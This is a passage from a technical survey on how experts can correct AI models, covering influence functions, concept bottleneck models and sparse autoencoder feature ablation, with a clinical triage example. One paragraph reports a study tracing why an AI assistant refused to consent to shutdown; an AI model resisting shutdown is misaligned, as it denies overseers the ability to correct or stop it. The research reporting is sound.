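The Hessian is the average of *x*², which is 7.5, so each influence is minus the gradient divided by 7.5. The wrong record's influence is the largest in magnitude, at −0.84. For a new patient with five warning signs, the model gives a score of 3.5 instead of 5, and the wrong record's influence on that score is 5 × −0.84 = −4.2. Deleting the record should change the score by −¼ × −4.2 = 1.05, to 4.55. Retraining without it actually gives 5. The estimate falls short because one record in four carries a lot of weight. Among thousands of similar records, the gap would nearly vanish. If the physician corrects the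 label to 3 instead, the formula correctly predicts a slope of exactly 1.

The last record is correct, but it has the second-largest influence because that patient had the most warning signs. If engineers deleted it, the slope would fall to 0.36. A large influence is a reason to read a record, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the record is wrong.

### Why the calculation is expensive

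Inverting the Hessian is a single division when a model has one parameter, but with *p* parameters the Hessian has *p*² entries and inverting it takes on the order of *p*³ operations. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters would have a trillion entries, and language models have billions of parameters.

Koh and Liang don't build the whole table because they need only the product of its inverse and ∇f, which an iterative method can approximate. They calculate this product once for each behaviour and multiply it by the gradient of every training example. Even this is slow for large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that each iteration takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and that an accurate answer often requires thousands of iterations.

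Grosse and colleagues use a shortcut called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer's curvature with two small tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the strength of the curvature along each direction the tables give. It was about as accurate as the iterative method and far faster, and Grosse and colleagues applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

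*Gradient similarity* scores an example by how closely its gradient lines up with the gradient of the behaviour, without using the Hessian. This takes little compute, but it ignores how the other examples limit that example's effect on the model. When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian for a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, although many of them did harm.

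How much the Hessian matters seems to depend on the task. Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity at identifying the most damaging advice. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) found that gradient similarity was little better than chance at identifying harmful preference pairs, but better than influence functions at identifying helpful ones.

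Computing gradients also takes a lot of memory, because the network's intermediate results have to be stored. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by only running the model forwards. It estimates ∇f by nudging the parameters in 30 random directions and measuring how the loss changes. It uses more of these measurements to find a parameter change that approximates H⁻¹∇f. It then measures the loss on each training example before and after a small step along that change, and the difference gives the example's influence. With the language model Llama-2-7B, this cut peak memory in the most demanding step from 34.4 to 13.3 gigabytes, but the whole calculation still took about 44 hours.

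All these shortcuts approximate a formula that doesn't quite fit neural networks. The derivation assumes there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it, but large networks have many equally good settings, and engineers usually stop training early. In Koh and Liang's tests, the predicted and actual effects of deleting an example matched closely for a simple model and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small network. Grosse and colleagues cite later studies that found poor agreement in modern networks, and interpret the influence function more modestly, as an estimate of what would happen if engineers adjusted the finished model to fit one example better without changing its parameters or other predictions much. Engineers therefore need to retrain the model after a repair to see whether it worked.

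### What the expert does with the ranking

In the clinic, the physician would first give the engineers some of the model's wrong recommendations, along with the correct levels. The engineers would calculate how much each past case contributed to those errors and sort the cases accordingly. The physician would then read down the list until the hours ran out, deciding whether to keep, relabel or remove each case.

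Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 20,000 patients and 127 facts about each. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to see from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger parameters than the input for being a child. But when they used influence functions to trace the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records.

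At the rate in the clinic's table, a physician could read those four records in an hour. All four labels are correct, so relabelling them would be a mistake. The data contain too few children, and the remedy is to find more of their records. The ranking can help a physician reach that conclusion, but the physician still has to make the judgment.

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence could guide a reviewer to wrong labels. They took 4,147 emails from a public spam dataset, Enron1, reversed the labels on a random 10% and trained a simple classifier on the words in each email. A simulated reviewer then checked the emails one at a time and corrected any reversed label. Koh and Liang compared checking the most influential emails first, checking those with the highest loss first, and checking in random order. Since there was no particular prediction to explain, they used *self-influence*,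 which estimates how much the model's loss on an email would rise if that email were removed from the training data.

Over 40 repetitions, checking by influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than either alternative. Koh and Liang show the results only as curves. For comparison, a reviewer who checked a random fifth of the emails, about 830, would expect to find 83 of the 415 reversed labels.

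The test is easier than real label checking. The simulated reviewer recognised every wrong label, which real reviewers don't. The errors were also scattered at random, so each one contradicted the correct labels on similar emails. Methods that need less computation may do just as well on errors like these. In a similar test in *f-INE* (2025), on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, influence functions recovered nearly 4% fewer of the wrong labels than TracIn, a form of gradient similarity that adds up scores from several stages of training.

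### Errors that agree with one another

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a wrong label tends to have high self-influence because the model has to adjust specifically to fit it, while clean examples have low self-influence because the rest of the data supports them. But consistent errors also support one another. The hospital records behind the triage fault nearly all show the same pattern, so each would have low self-influence. Like entropy, self-influence misses the fault the clinic most wants to find, and the physician could spend the 40 hours reading unusual but harmless cases.

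Measuring influence on cases that an expert has already judged avoids this problem. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) tests such a method on the same Enron emails. The method starts from a small set of correctly labelled emails and selects the training examples most responsible for the model's mistakes on them. A simulated reviewer did better with this selection than with one based on self-influence.

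*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to bias among the people who label preference pairs. Labellers may favour an answer because it is long or because it flatters the user. Min and colleagues made two biased versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data by reversing some of the labels. In one version, 6.6% of the labels wrongly favoured the longer answer. In the other, 4.2% wrongly favoured the more flattering one. They trained a reward model on each version and measured every pair's influence on a *validation set*, made up of separate pairs chosen to be free of the bias. For length bias, the preferred answers in this set were helpful and short. If a training pair makes the reward model worse on the validation set, its label may well be biased.

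Influence functions ranked a randomly chosen biased pair above a randomly chosen sound one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for flattery bias. Other ranking methods did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Min and colleagues then returned to the original data, without planted errors. Human annotators judged the 100 pairs that ranked worst for length bias and another 100 drawn at random.

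| | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-ranked pairs | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |

This is direct evidence that influence functions can save human effort, because the same amount of reading exposed 3.6 times as many errors. The clinic's table assumed that one training case in four would be bad. If 47% were bad, the physician would find 68 faults in 144 cases and remove about 950 errors a year, compared with 19 faults and about 260 errors if 13% were bad. The survey was small, though, and covered a bias fairly easy to describe. It also showed why someone should read the list, since an algorithm that reversed all 100 top-ranked labels would have made 38 correct ones wrong.

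The validation set also takes expert time, but perhaps not much. Min and colleagues could still detect the bias accurately with 50 validation pairs. At five minutes each, 50 judgements would take the physician about four hours, which matches the set-up time in the clinic's table. But the pairs have to resemble the training data. With a validation set from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

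Another experiment by Min and colleagues uses a few expert labels to improve a larger set from a non-expert. It simulates an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both add up scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights; Alice, for example, marks answers down for verbosity. A reward model is trained on Bob's labels, and influence functions identify which of those labels help or hurt its accuracy on Alice's pairs. A simple classifier is then used to compare the helpful and harmful labels and determine how Bob should change his weights.

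After the adjustment, agreement between Bob's labels and Alice's rose by 15.8%, and as few as 50 labels from Alice were enough. If this worked with people, the clinic's physician could label 50 cases and leave thousands to less specialised staff. But Bob is a formula that uses exactly the same quality scores as Alice. A real novice might misjudge whether an answer is correct, and better weights wouldn't fix that. Min and colleagues say experiments with real people should come next.

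### Selecting data without a reviewer

Much of the recent work on influence involves no reviewer. An algorithm ranks the training examples, and engineers keep or drop a fixed share without reading them. These studies show whether the rankings are good, but they save computing rather than reviewers' time.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, labeled by which one people preferred. They ranked the pairs by influence on 100 validation pairs, dropped the worst and retrained a small reward model. Dropping 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Dropping 15% left accuracy roughly unchanged. The gain is small, given that they cite an estimate that 20 to 40% of such preference data is noisy.

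In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) select worked solutions for teaching a model mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the full set and noted which test questions it started getting right and which it started getting wrong. They then removed the 10% of solutions that contributed little to the gains and most to the new errors. The retrained model solved 81.1% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 77.2% after training on the full set and 78.4% after removing 10% at random. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences were negligible on some harder tests.

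Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, change how engineers describe the behaviour they are tracing. They use pairs of responses, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Earlier methods gave every pair equal weight when calculating ∇f. PRISM gives more weight to pairs in which the model already leans towards the behaviour:

weight = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's likelihoods for the two responses, adjusted for length. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the pair's weight is 0.75. The reasoning is that further training can most easily strengthen a behaviour where the model already tends towards it.

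Lin and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the top 5% of about 270,000 examples. PRISM's selection was best or tied for best on most of the benchmarks, though the gains were uneven. With Llama-2-7B, PRISM's selection led to 38.9% exact answers on a multilingual test, compared with 31.4% for a random 5%, but the random selection did slightly better on a test of general knowledge.

They also used PRISM to remove harmful data. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data contained mathematical mistakes, Llama-3.1-8B was dishonest in 55.8% of test cases. Removing the examples that PRISM ranked worst reduced this to 47.8%, while removing the same number at random reduced it to 50.4%. These are single runs too, so part of the improvement could be luck. Lin and colleagues describe the scores as decision support and recommend that people review the data engineers select or remove.

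In other studies the only saving is in computing. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient similarity to choose mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Normally the model has to write several answers to a problem before engineers can estimate how useful the problem is, and writing them takes about nine times as long as the training update. Zhu and colleagues instead reuse answers generated before training. When trained at each stage on the 10% of problems estimated to be most useful, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned 2.66 times as fast, measured in training steps, as it did on the full set. A computer can check the answers to these problems, so there were no expert hours to save. In a study by He and colleagues, ZOIF was used to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000. A small model trained on them averaged 52.0%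 on three benchmarks, against 49.7% with random examples. Again nobody read the examples, so the benefit of ZOIF is that engineers can rank them on cheaper hardware.

### How far a repair reaches

A corrected label is still correct when the clinic changes models, so the repair can serve later models too. But the old model's ranking determined which records the physician checked, and that ranking may suit a new model less well. Humane and colleagues used Llama to select mathematics examples, trained a model from another family, Qwen, on them, and found no consistent benefit. Paulo and colleagues compared three model families and found that one model's ranking worked on the others, but less well than each model's own ranking. The clinic would keep its corrections, but a new model might depend most on records the physician had never read.

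Correcting a bad source one example at a time can also leave most of the problem in place. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of career advice examples with the highest influence, the share of harmful answers fell only from 45% to 40%. When they removed the 20% with the lowest influence, it rose to nearly 55%, because the more influential examples now made up a larger share of the data. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that examples within one bad dataset differ in how much misbehaviour they cause. But even the least influential career examples were harmful, and a model trained only on them still misbehaved.

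This makes the physician's understanding of the source more valuable than the individual corrections. After a few dozen records of patients over 75 from the same hospital, the physician may recognise the policy behind them and can tell the engineers to review all of that hospital's records for older patients. Those few hours of the physician's work might then lead to thousands of repaired cases. In the clinic's table, each repaired case counts as a net reduction of only 14 errors a year, so the table would understate the value of such a discovery. However, dropping all those records would be risky because older adults are often scarce in the data already.

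Sometimes the influential training examples contain no error for an expert to correct. Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For their largest model, the most influential passage they found came from a novel in which a lonely spaceship computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The passage might explain the answer, but there is nothing wrong with it. They also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so removing one novel would probably change little. They analysed only pretraining and left open how to trace a behaviour through pretraining and fine-tuning together. A clinic that fine-tunes a vendor's model can correct its own patient records, but it usually has no access to the vendor's pretraining text.

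## The case for correcting components in systems built from readable parts

Some AI systems work in stages, and people can read what each stage passes to the next. The clinic could build its triage model this way. One stage would list the symptoms in an intake note, another would estimate the patient's risks, and a third would turn those risks into a level of urgency. When the model ranks the 82-year-old with the sprained wrist first, the physician can read the intermediate results and look for the stage that introduced the mistake.

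Supporters of component-level feedback also value such systems because engineers can test a repair before they build it. The physician corrects one stage's results by hand for a sample of patients, and the engineers run the later stages on the corrected results. If the recommendations improve, a better version of that stage is worth building. If they don't, the clinic has lost some of the physician's time but avoided the engineering work.

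### Trying out repairs on a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran this kind of test on a system that writes captions for photographs. The system had three stages:

1. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000, and gives each word a score.
2. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the image.
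3. A reranker compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

Crowd workers first judged the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% satisfactory. Workers then simulated a better version of each stage by correcting its output. For the detector, they added missing objects and activities to the word lists and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked captions that were badly written or described something implausible. They weren't shown the image, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers fed each set of corrections back into the system, ran the remaining stages, and had workers judge the new captions.

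| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain | Maximum cost of corrections | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% | $450 | $44 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% | $900 | $600 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% | $250 | $16 |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% | $1,600 | $55 |

Correcting the reranker improved the captions one and a half times as much as correcting the detector, and cost little more than half as much. The designers had expected the detector to matter most. Correcting the language model took the most human effort and gave the smallest gain, because most captions with bad language had other faults too.

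Paying for corrections showed which component to improve, but someone still had to build the better reranker. Engineers may also be unable to match the nearly perfect stage that the workers simulated. Still, the corrections suggested what to change. The reranker often chose captions containing words that the detector had scored low, so Nushi and colleagues recommend giving more weight to how well a caption fits the image.

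The language corrections could also be used directly, since the system often repeated the same phrases. Filtering out what workers had flagged removed 25.0% of the top captions for the 1,000 images and 16.1% of those for the full set of 40,504. Workers didn't judge the replacement captions in the full set, so the 16.1% figure shows how widely the corrections applied but not how much they helped. On the 1,000 images, the corrections had raised satisfaction by only 1.5 points.

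### When a good repair doesn't help

One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed the word with a low score, the language model had built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence. When several stages contribute to one mistake like this, the problem is called *entanglement*, and correcting only one stage may achieve little. Engineers can detect it by testing corrections separately and then together. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the reranker's top ten, so perfect reranking alone could satisfy them on only about 81%. Correcting all three stages took the system past that limit because the earlier stages then supplied better captions to choose from.

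Correctly fixing a component can also make the final result worse, which the paper calls *non-monotonic error*. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Workers corrected the word list, but the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original caption. Across the 1,000 images, correcting only the activities lowered satisfaction slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than correcting both did.

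The clinic could have the same problem. Suppose the first stage often misses signs of frailty, and the second has learned to use age as a substitute. If engineers fix only the first stage, the second will still adjust for age. The system will then count the same risk twice and move older patients even further up the queue, although the physician's correction was right.

Testing every stage also takes more judgements than the clinic can easily supply. For each patient, the physician would judge the original recommendation, correct three stages and judge three new recommendations, making seven judgements in all. At twelve judgements an hour, 40 hours would cover 68 patients. The gap between the reranker and the detector in the captioning study was 5.6 points, which would be about four patients in 68, and chance could easily reverse a difference that small.

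### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* is a neural network with a readable part in the middle. It estimates a list of concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can correct the bone spur estimate and the model recomputes the grade.

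Suppose the triage model has three concepts and adds them up with fixed weights. For the 82-year-old, it has wrongly estimated a 90% chance of unstable vital signs:

| | Weight | Model's estimate | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unstable vital signs | 4 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Frailty | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Starting value | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
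| Total | | | 2.45 | −1.15 |

The model calculates the chance that the patient is urgent as 1 / (1 + e^−total). This chance falls from 92% to 24% when the physician sets "unstable vital signs" to zero. But this corrects the recommendation for only one patient, and the model may make the same mistake with the next 82-year-old. For a lasting repair, engineers have to retrain the part that estimates the concepts or change the weights.

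The bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly smaller errors than an ordinary network. When identifying 200 species of birds, the best bottleneck model got 19.9% of the pictures wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The same design can work with a language model, which answers a fixed list of questions about the intake note. A simple rule then turns the answers into a level of urgency.

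### Choosing which concept to ask about

Checking every concept for every patient would take too long, so Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the system choose what to ask. Their rule gives each concept a score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × expected effect − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's estimate for the concept. The expected effect is how much the answer should change the probability of the current prediction. Engineers scale all three quantities to run from 0 to 1 and tune α, β and γ on held-out data. The system asks about the highest-scoring concept, updates its prediction, and continues until it reaches the spending limit. Here is an invented example for one patient, with all three weights set to 1:

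| Question | Uncertainty | Expected effect | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the vital signs unstable? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Is the patient frail? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Is a bone broken? | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The cost term moves the question about vital signs, which a nurse can read off a monitor, ahead of the question about the broken bone, which needs an X-ray.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the rule on birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays. For the chest X-rays, they used specialists' advice to rate the difficulty of judging each sign as 1, 3 or 10. On all three datasets, the rule did better than asking questions at random or in the best fixed order. The size of the advantage is less clear, since the paper reports the gain from five questions as 5–10% in one place and 20–25% in another. The answers came from stored labels, so the system never received a wrong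 or hesitant reply from a person.

More questions can do harm when the expert makes mistakes. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built an artificial task in which models sort pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck model started at 84.5% and responded to corrections as follows:

| Who corrects | Up to one concept per robot | Up to three | All |
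|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One well-chosen question brought nearly all the benefit, and results with the fallible expert were best when it was asked only that one. The language model had about the same average accuracy as the expert but did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. An expert's value therefore depends on being right about the concepts that the model being corrected gets wrong, which average accuracy may not show.

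A second task measured how much human work the models saved. They checked completed Sudoku grids against the 27 rules for rows, columns and blocks, and passed the grids they were unsure about to a person. They had to be right on 99% of the grids they decided themselves. An ordinary network could decide 2.6% of the grids, while a concept bottleneck model could decide 79.8%. When a person checked up to three rules on each uncertain grid, the concept bottleneck model could decide 84.0%. Checking all 27 rules raised this to 88.5%, but the work saved, after subtracting the person's effort, fell from 81.9% with up to three checks to 74.5%. The 74.5% figure varied a lot between runs, but the extra checks clearly helped little for the effort they took.

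### Changing the weights by hand

A model uses the same weights for every case, so changing one can make a correction last. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried changing weights in a model that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public dataset. They used the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts and a model trained on images and text to estimate how strongly each concept appeared in a picture, so nobody had to label concepts by hand.

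The researchers found four causes of error. The test label could be wrong or ambiguous, which no change to the model would fix. The list could lack the concept needed to tell two categories apart, which would mean adding it and retraining. The model could misjudge a concept, which a person can correct for that picture. Or the concepts could be right and the weights wrong. Their editing procedure deals with the wrong weights:

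1. Find a wrong prediction for which the concept estimates look right.
2. Choose a concept that is strong in the picture and matters for the correct category but not for the wrong one. To turn "cricket" into "grasshopper", they chose "a green color".
3. Raise its weight for the correct category and lower it by the same amount for the wrong one, by slightly more than it takes to change the prediction.
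4. Check what happens to other pictures.

Five such edits changed 10 of the 4.5 million weights in the final layer. They corrected 38 predictions and introduced 17 errors, which raised overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. In the ten affected categories, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. Oikarinen and colleagues measured these gains on the validation images and reported only edits that helped, so the improvement might be smaller on new images.

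These edits caused nearly one new error for every two they removed, a worse ratio than the clinic's table assumed for internal repairs. At this ratio, inspecting internal parts would remove a net 387 errors a year instead of 540. Checking training data would remove 504, so it would be the better use of the physician's time.

### What people do with the controls

The experiments on choosing concepts used stored or simulated answers, and the benefits are smaller when real people make the corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. Seven of them made a total of 93 changes to concepts, but only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. These seven diagnosed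 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the five who changed nothing.

The doctors' changes often made the concepts more accurate. Furby and colleagues think this didn't improve the diagnoses because the model weighted the concepts differently than a doctor would. The group was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. In a larger study with 104 people playing blackjack, seeing the concepts improved their play, but changing them brought no significant gain.

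Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 members of the public. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and another classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. The model was right on 80% of the items they saw.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
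| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Those who did were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. They may have been more careful to begin with, but leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference with the emails. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help when people find the task hard and can easily recognise the concepts. Anyone can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but whether an email shows "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. In triage, unstable vital signs are more like the striped chest, and frailty is probably more like time pressure.

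Even with the sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the concepts the model got wrong. A clinic that relies on physicians to catch such errors should expect them to miss many.

### Missing concepts and leaking information

Nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. In one version of the robot task, the list covered only the six types of foot seen in training, and 40% of the test robots had other types. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the rest. Overall, it stayed about two points behind the ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three designs that let other information from the image reach the decision, and none beat the ordinary network either. In the clinic, a model whose list left out age would probably miss part of the added risk that Nguyen found in patients over 80, even if the physician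 carefully corrected everything else.

Engineers can have an algorithm write a longer list, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, but correcting the concepts can then lower accuracy. When another model labelled the robot concepts, replacing all its estimates with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The reason is *leakage*, in which a concept's score also encodes information about other things. A score of 0.70 for frailty might partly encode the patient's age, and the final layer might rely on that. When the physician replaces 0.70 with a plain yes, that information is lost. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by rounding the model's own estimates to yes or no, which lowered accuracy by a similar amount without correcting anything.

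Leakage doesn't affect every model so badly. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that correcting concepts improved results on ImageNet and on bird images. A control experiment changed just as many values but with the concept labels shuffled. Its results indicate that the benefit depends on changing the concepts with the right names.

Better labels from an expert are another remedy. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses expert labels on a few hundred images to estimate the concepts in similar images. With labels on 340 bird images, 7% of the training set, the best model scored 0.89 for concept accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard concept bottleneck model with labels on every image scored 0.86, and the best model with only machine labels scored 0.79. At five minutes a case, labelling 340 triage cases would take the physician 28 hours.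 That would leave 12 of the 40 hours for corrections, though the labels would remain useful for later models.

All these methods need parts that people can read. Nushi and colleagues say their method also requires clear boundaries between the stages. Engineers can sometimes add a readable part, which can be ordinary text. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that writes a caption for an image and classifies the image from the caption alone. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the categories the system most often got wrong. But the added concept came from the correct category, so the experiment assumed that whoever corrected the caption already knew the answer.

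An existing network usually has no list of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) extracts concepts from a trained network automatically, but a person then has to name each one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. According to the paper, this doesn't scale to large numbers of concepts. A large language model can contain millions of features.

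## The case for correcting features inside a trained network

A trained network processes every case with the same internal parts, so one faulty part can cause errors in thousands of outputs. Supporters of correcting features argue that an expert who finds such a part needs to judge it only once. If a feature for old age pushes patients up the triage queue, weakening it changes the recommendations for all older patients, including those whose notes nobody has checked. This is why the clinic's table shows far more errors removed by an internal repair than by a corrected recommendation or training case.

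Supporters also say that this approach can work when the outputs and the training data contain nothing to correct. Suppose every patient over 75 in the clinic's records needed urgent care, and no younger patient did. A model could learn to judge urgency by symptoms or by age, and both rules would fit every past case. The physician would find no wrong labels, and no wrong recommendations until a patient arrived for whom the two rules gave different answers. But by looking inside the model, the physician might see that it relies on age and tell the engineers that it shouldn't.

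### Proposals from Oxford and Goodfire

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, imagines a family doctor using an AI system for diagnosis. The system blames a patient's tiredness on iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which this assumption fails, and says so in ordinary language. A software agent then takes five steps:

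1. It turns the remark into a hypothesis about which internal parts hold the assumption.
2. It traces the parts responsible for the error.
3. It tries several ways of changing them and predicts the side effects of each.
4. It makes the least harmful change permanent.
5. It tests the repair and tells the doctor what changed.

The doctor doesn't need to know how the model works, and the correction should help every later patient from the same group. Barez presents this as a proposal and reports no results. The proposal assumes that changing the part behind an error will repair the error, which isn't always true.

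A permanent repair would spread an expert's mistakes as widely as their insights. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the correction makes it give more weight to jet lag. But these symptoms after a flight can also mean a dangerous blood clot in the lung, which a model that learned to expect jet lag could miss in many patients.

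Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes correcting a model while it learns. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining AI models, argues that an expert's written comment contains far more information than a score or a preference, and that ordinary training discards most of it. In its example, a model trained on mathematics answers written in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the speech. Goodfire wants to break each training update into labelled features, match them to a comment such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and let the model learn only the mathematics. The clinic could similarly let its model learn everything from the skewed hospital's records except how they treat age.

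Goodfire warns that simply deleting the pirate features from the update fails because the model still learns the same behaviour in another way. It says other algorithms avoid this problem, but acknowledges that this is a toy example and that ordinary methods could also solve it, such as training on pairs of pirate and plain answers. It describes its techniques as early and suited to fairly simple behaviours.

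### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Both proposals need internal parts that people can recognise. The individual numbers in a network's activity, called neurons, rarely qualify, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity as a sum of features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₖvₖ + b + error

Here *x* is the list of numbers at one point in the network, each *v* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. The constant *b* is the same for every input, and the error is whatever the features don't reproduce. Engineers train the autoencoder on the network's activity from many texts. They penalise both the error and the features' total activity, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so someone has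 to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

Suppose the triage model's activity has only two numbers at some point, and its urgency score is three times the first minus the second. A positive score means urgent. For the 82-year-old with the sprained wrist, the activity is (1.2, 2.6), which an autoencoder might break down like this:

| Feature | Direction | How active it is | Effect on urgency score |
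|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Old age | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | +2 |
| Injured limb | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | +1 |

Neither number represents age alone, since the first also rises with chest pain and the second with an injured limb. The autoencoder separates age from these symptoms. Engineers can then *ablate* (switch off) the old-age feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Setting it to zero leaves an activity of (0, 1) and a score of −1, so the patient is no longer classified as urgent. The same change affects every other patient whose notes activate the feature.

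A real network has far too many features for an expert to read, and even ablating them one at a time would be slow. Engineers can estimate all the effects together:

effect of ablation ≈ −(how active the feature is) × (slope of the score along the feature's direction)

For old age the slope is 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1, so ablation should lower the score by 2. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope for every feature. The expert then reads only the features with large estimated effects, much as a physician using influence functions reads only the most influential records.

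### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this approach, which used SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) on a classifier that predicts profession from short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. No labelled example showed whether the classifier should use gender or profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

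1. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.
2. They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the classifier's accuracy and kept the 67 that mattered most.
3. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these, for instance, promoted language associated with women.
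4. They ablated those 55 features.
5. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biographies, to recover useful information that the ablation had removed.

| | Profession accuracy | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
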